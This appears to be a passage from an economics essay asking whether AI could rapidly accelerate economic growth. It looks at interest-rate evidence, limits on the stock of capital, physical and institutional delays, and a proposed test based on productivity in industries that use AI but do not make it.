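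No large rich country pays a real rate close to 11% on its long-term debt. This is good evidence that investors as a group aren't confident of a sudden acceleration in growth within ten years. It is only weak evidence that they give it less than a 10% chance, because the extra 0.6 points could easily be hidden by other influences on interest rates. Investors may also be wrong. Anyone sure of that could borrow at today's rates and repay the loan when money is plentiful, but few people can borrow enough to change those rates.

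This test partly answers Kokotajlo's objection. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so fear of catastrophe should raise real interest rates before growth changes. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors don't confidently expect either riches or disaster, though high rates alone couldn't show which they expected.

### Which delays AI could shorten

Sudden growth also requires a lot of physical equipment. The world's buildings, machines and infrastructure are worth roughly three times its yearly output, and perhaps 5% of them wear out each year. Investing a quarter of output adds about 8% to this stock, or a little over 3% after replacing what wears out. For the stock to grow by 19% a year, the world would have to invest about 72% of its output, and living standards would fall enormously for as long as it did so.

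The alternative is to get more out of existing machines and buildings. At today's rate of investment, the stock of them grows by about 14% in four years, so output could double in that time only if each produced about 75% more. Some of this increase is plausible, since AI could use the many offices and factories that stand empty at night. Erdil's self-copying machines would avoid the problem in another way, because each produces output worth its own cost in one year instead of three. But people would have to build the first generation in ordinary factories.

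AI can shorten the planning before construction, and robots could keep building sites running around the clock. AI has much less influence over how long physical and biological processes take. Concrete has to harden, and a trial of a drug that prevents heart attacks has to last long enough for some patients to have them. Better predictions could reduce the number of failed trials, but regulators would have to trust the predictions before letting anyone skip a trial.

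Institutional delays are harder to predict because people can remove them quickly or make them longer. AI can prepare a planning application in minutes, but the committee that reviews it may still meet only once a month. Producing more paperwork also won't persuade residents who don't want a data centre. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

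A new firm that organises its work around AI from the start doesn't have to persuade long-serving managers to change, and in online services it could take customers from slower companies within months. Hospitals, banks and airlines have more protection, because a newcomer needs licences and people's trust. Faster progress may also provoke more resistance. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the costs of moving workers between jobs rise with the speed of change. A government facing sudden unemployment might well restrict the technology responsible.

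Measuring productivity growth in industries that use AI but don't make it, such as insurance, retail and logistics, over two or three years in which AI improves faster than before would settle the question. Leaving out data centres, chipmakers and AI companies separates the gains from using AI from the money spent on building it. If productivity growth in the remaining industries rose from around 2% a year to 5% and then 10%, the acceleration would be reaching the wider economy, but if it stayed near 2% while AI research kept speeding up, the acceleration would be confined to AI and the industries that build it.
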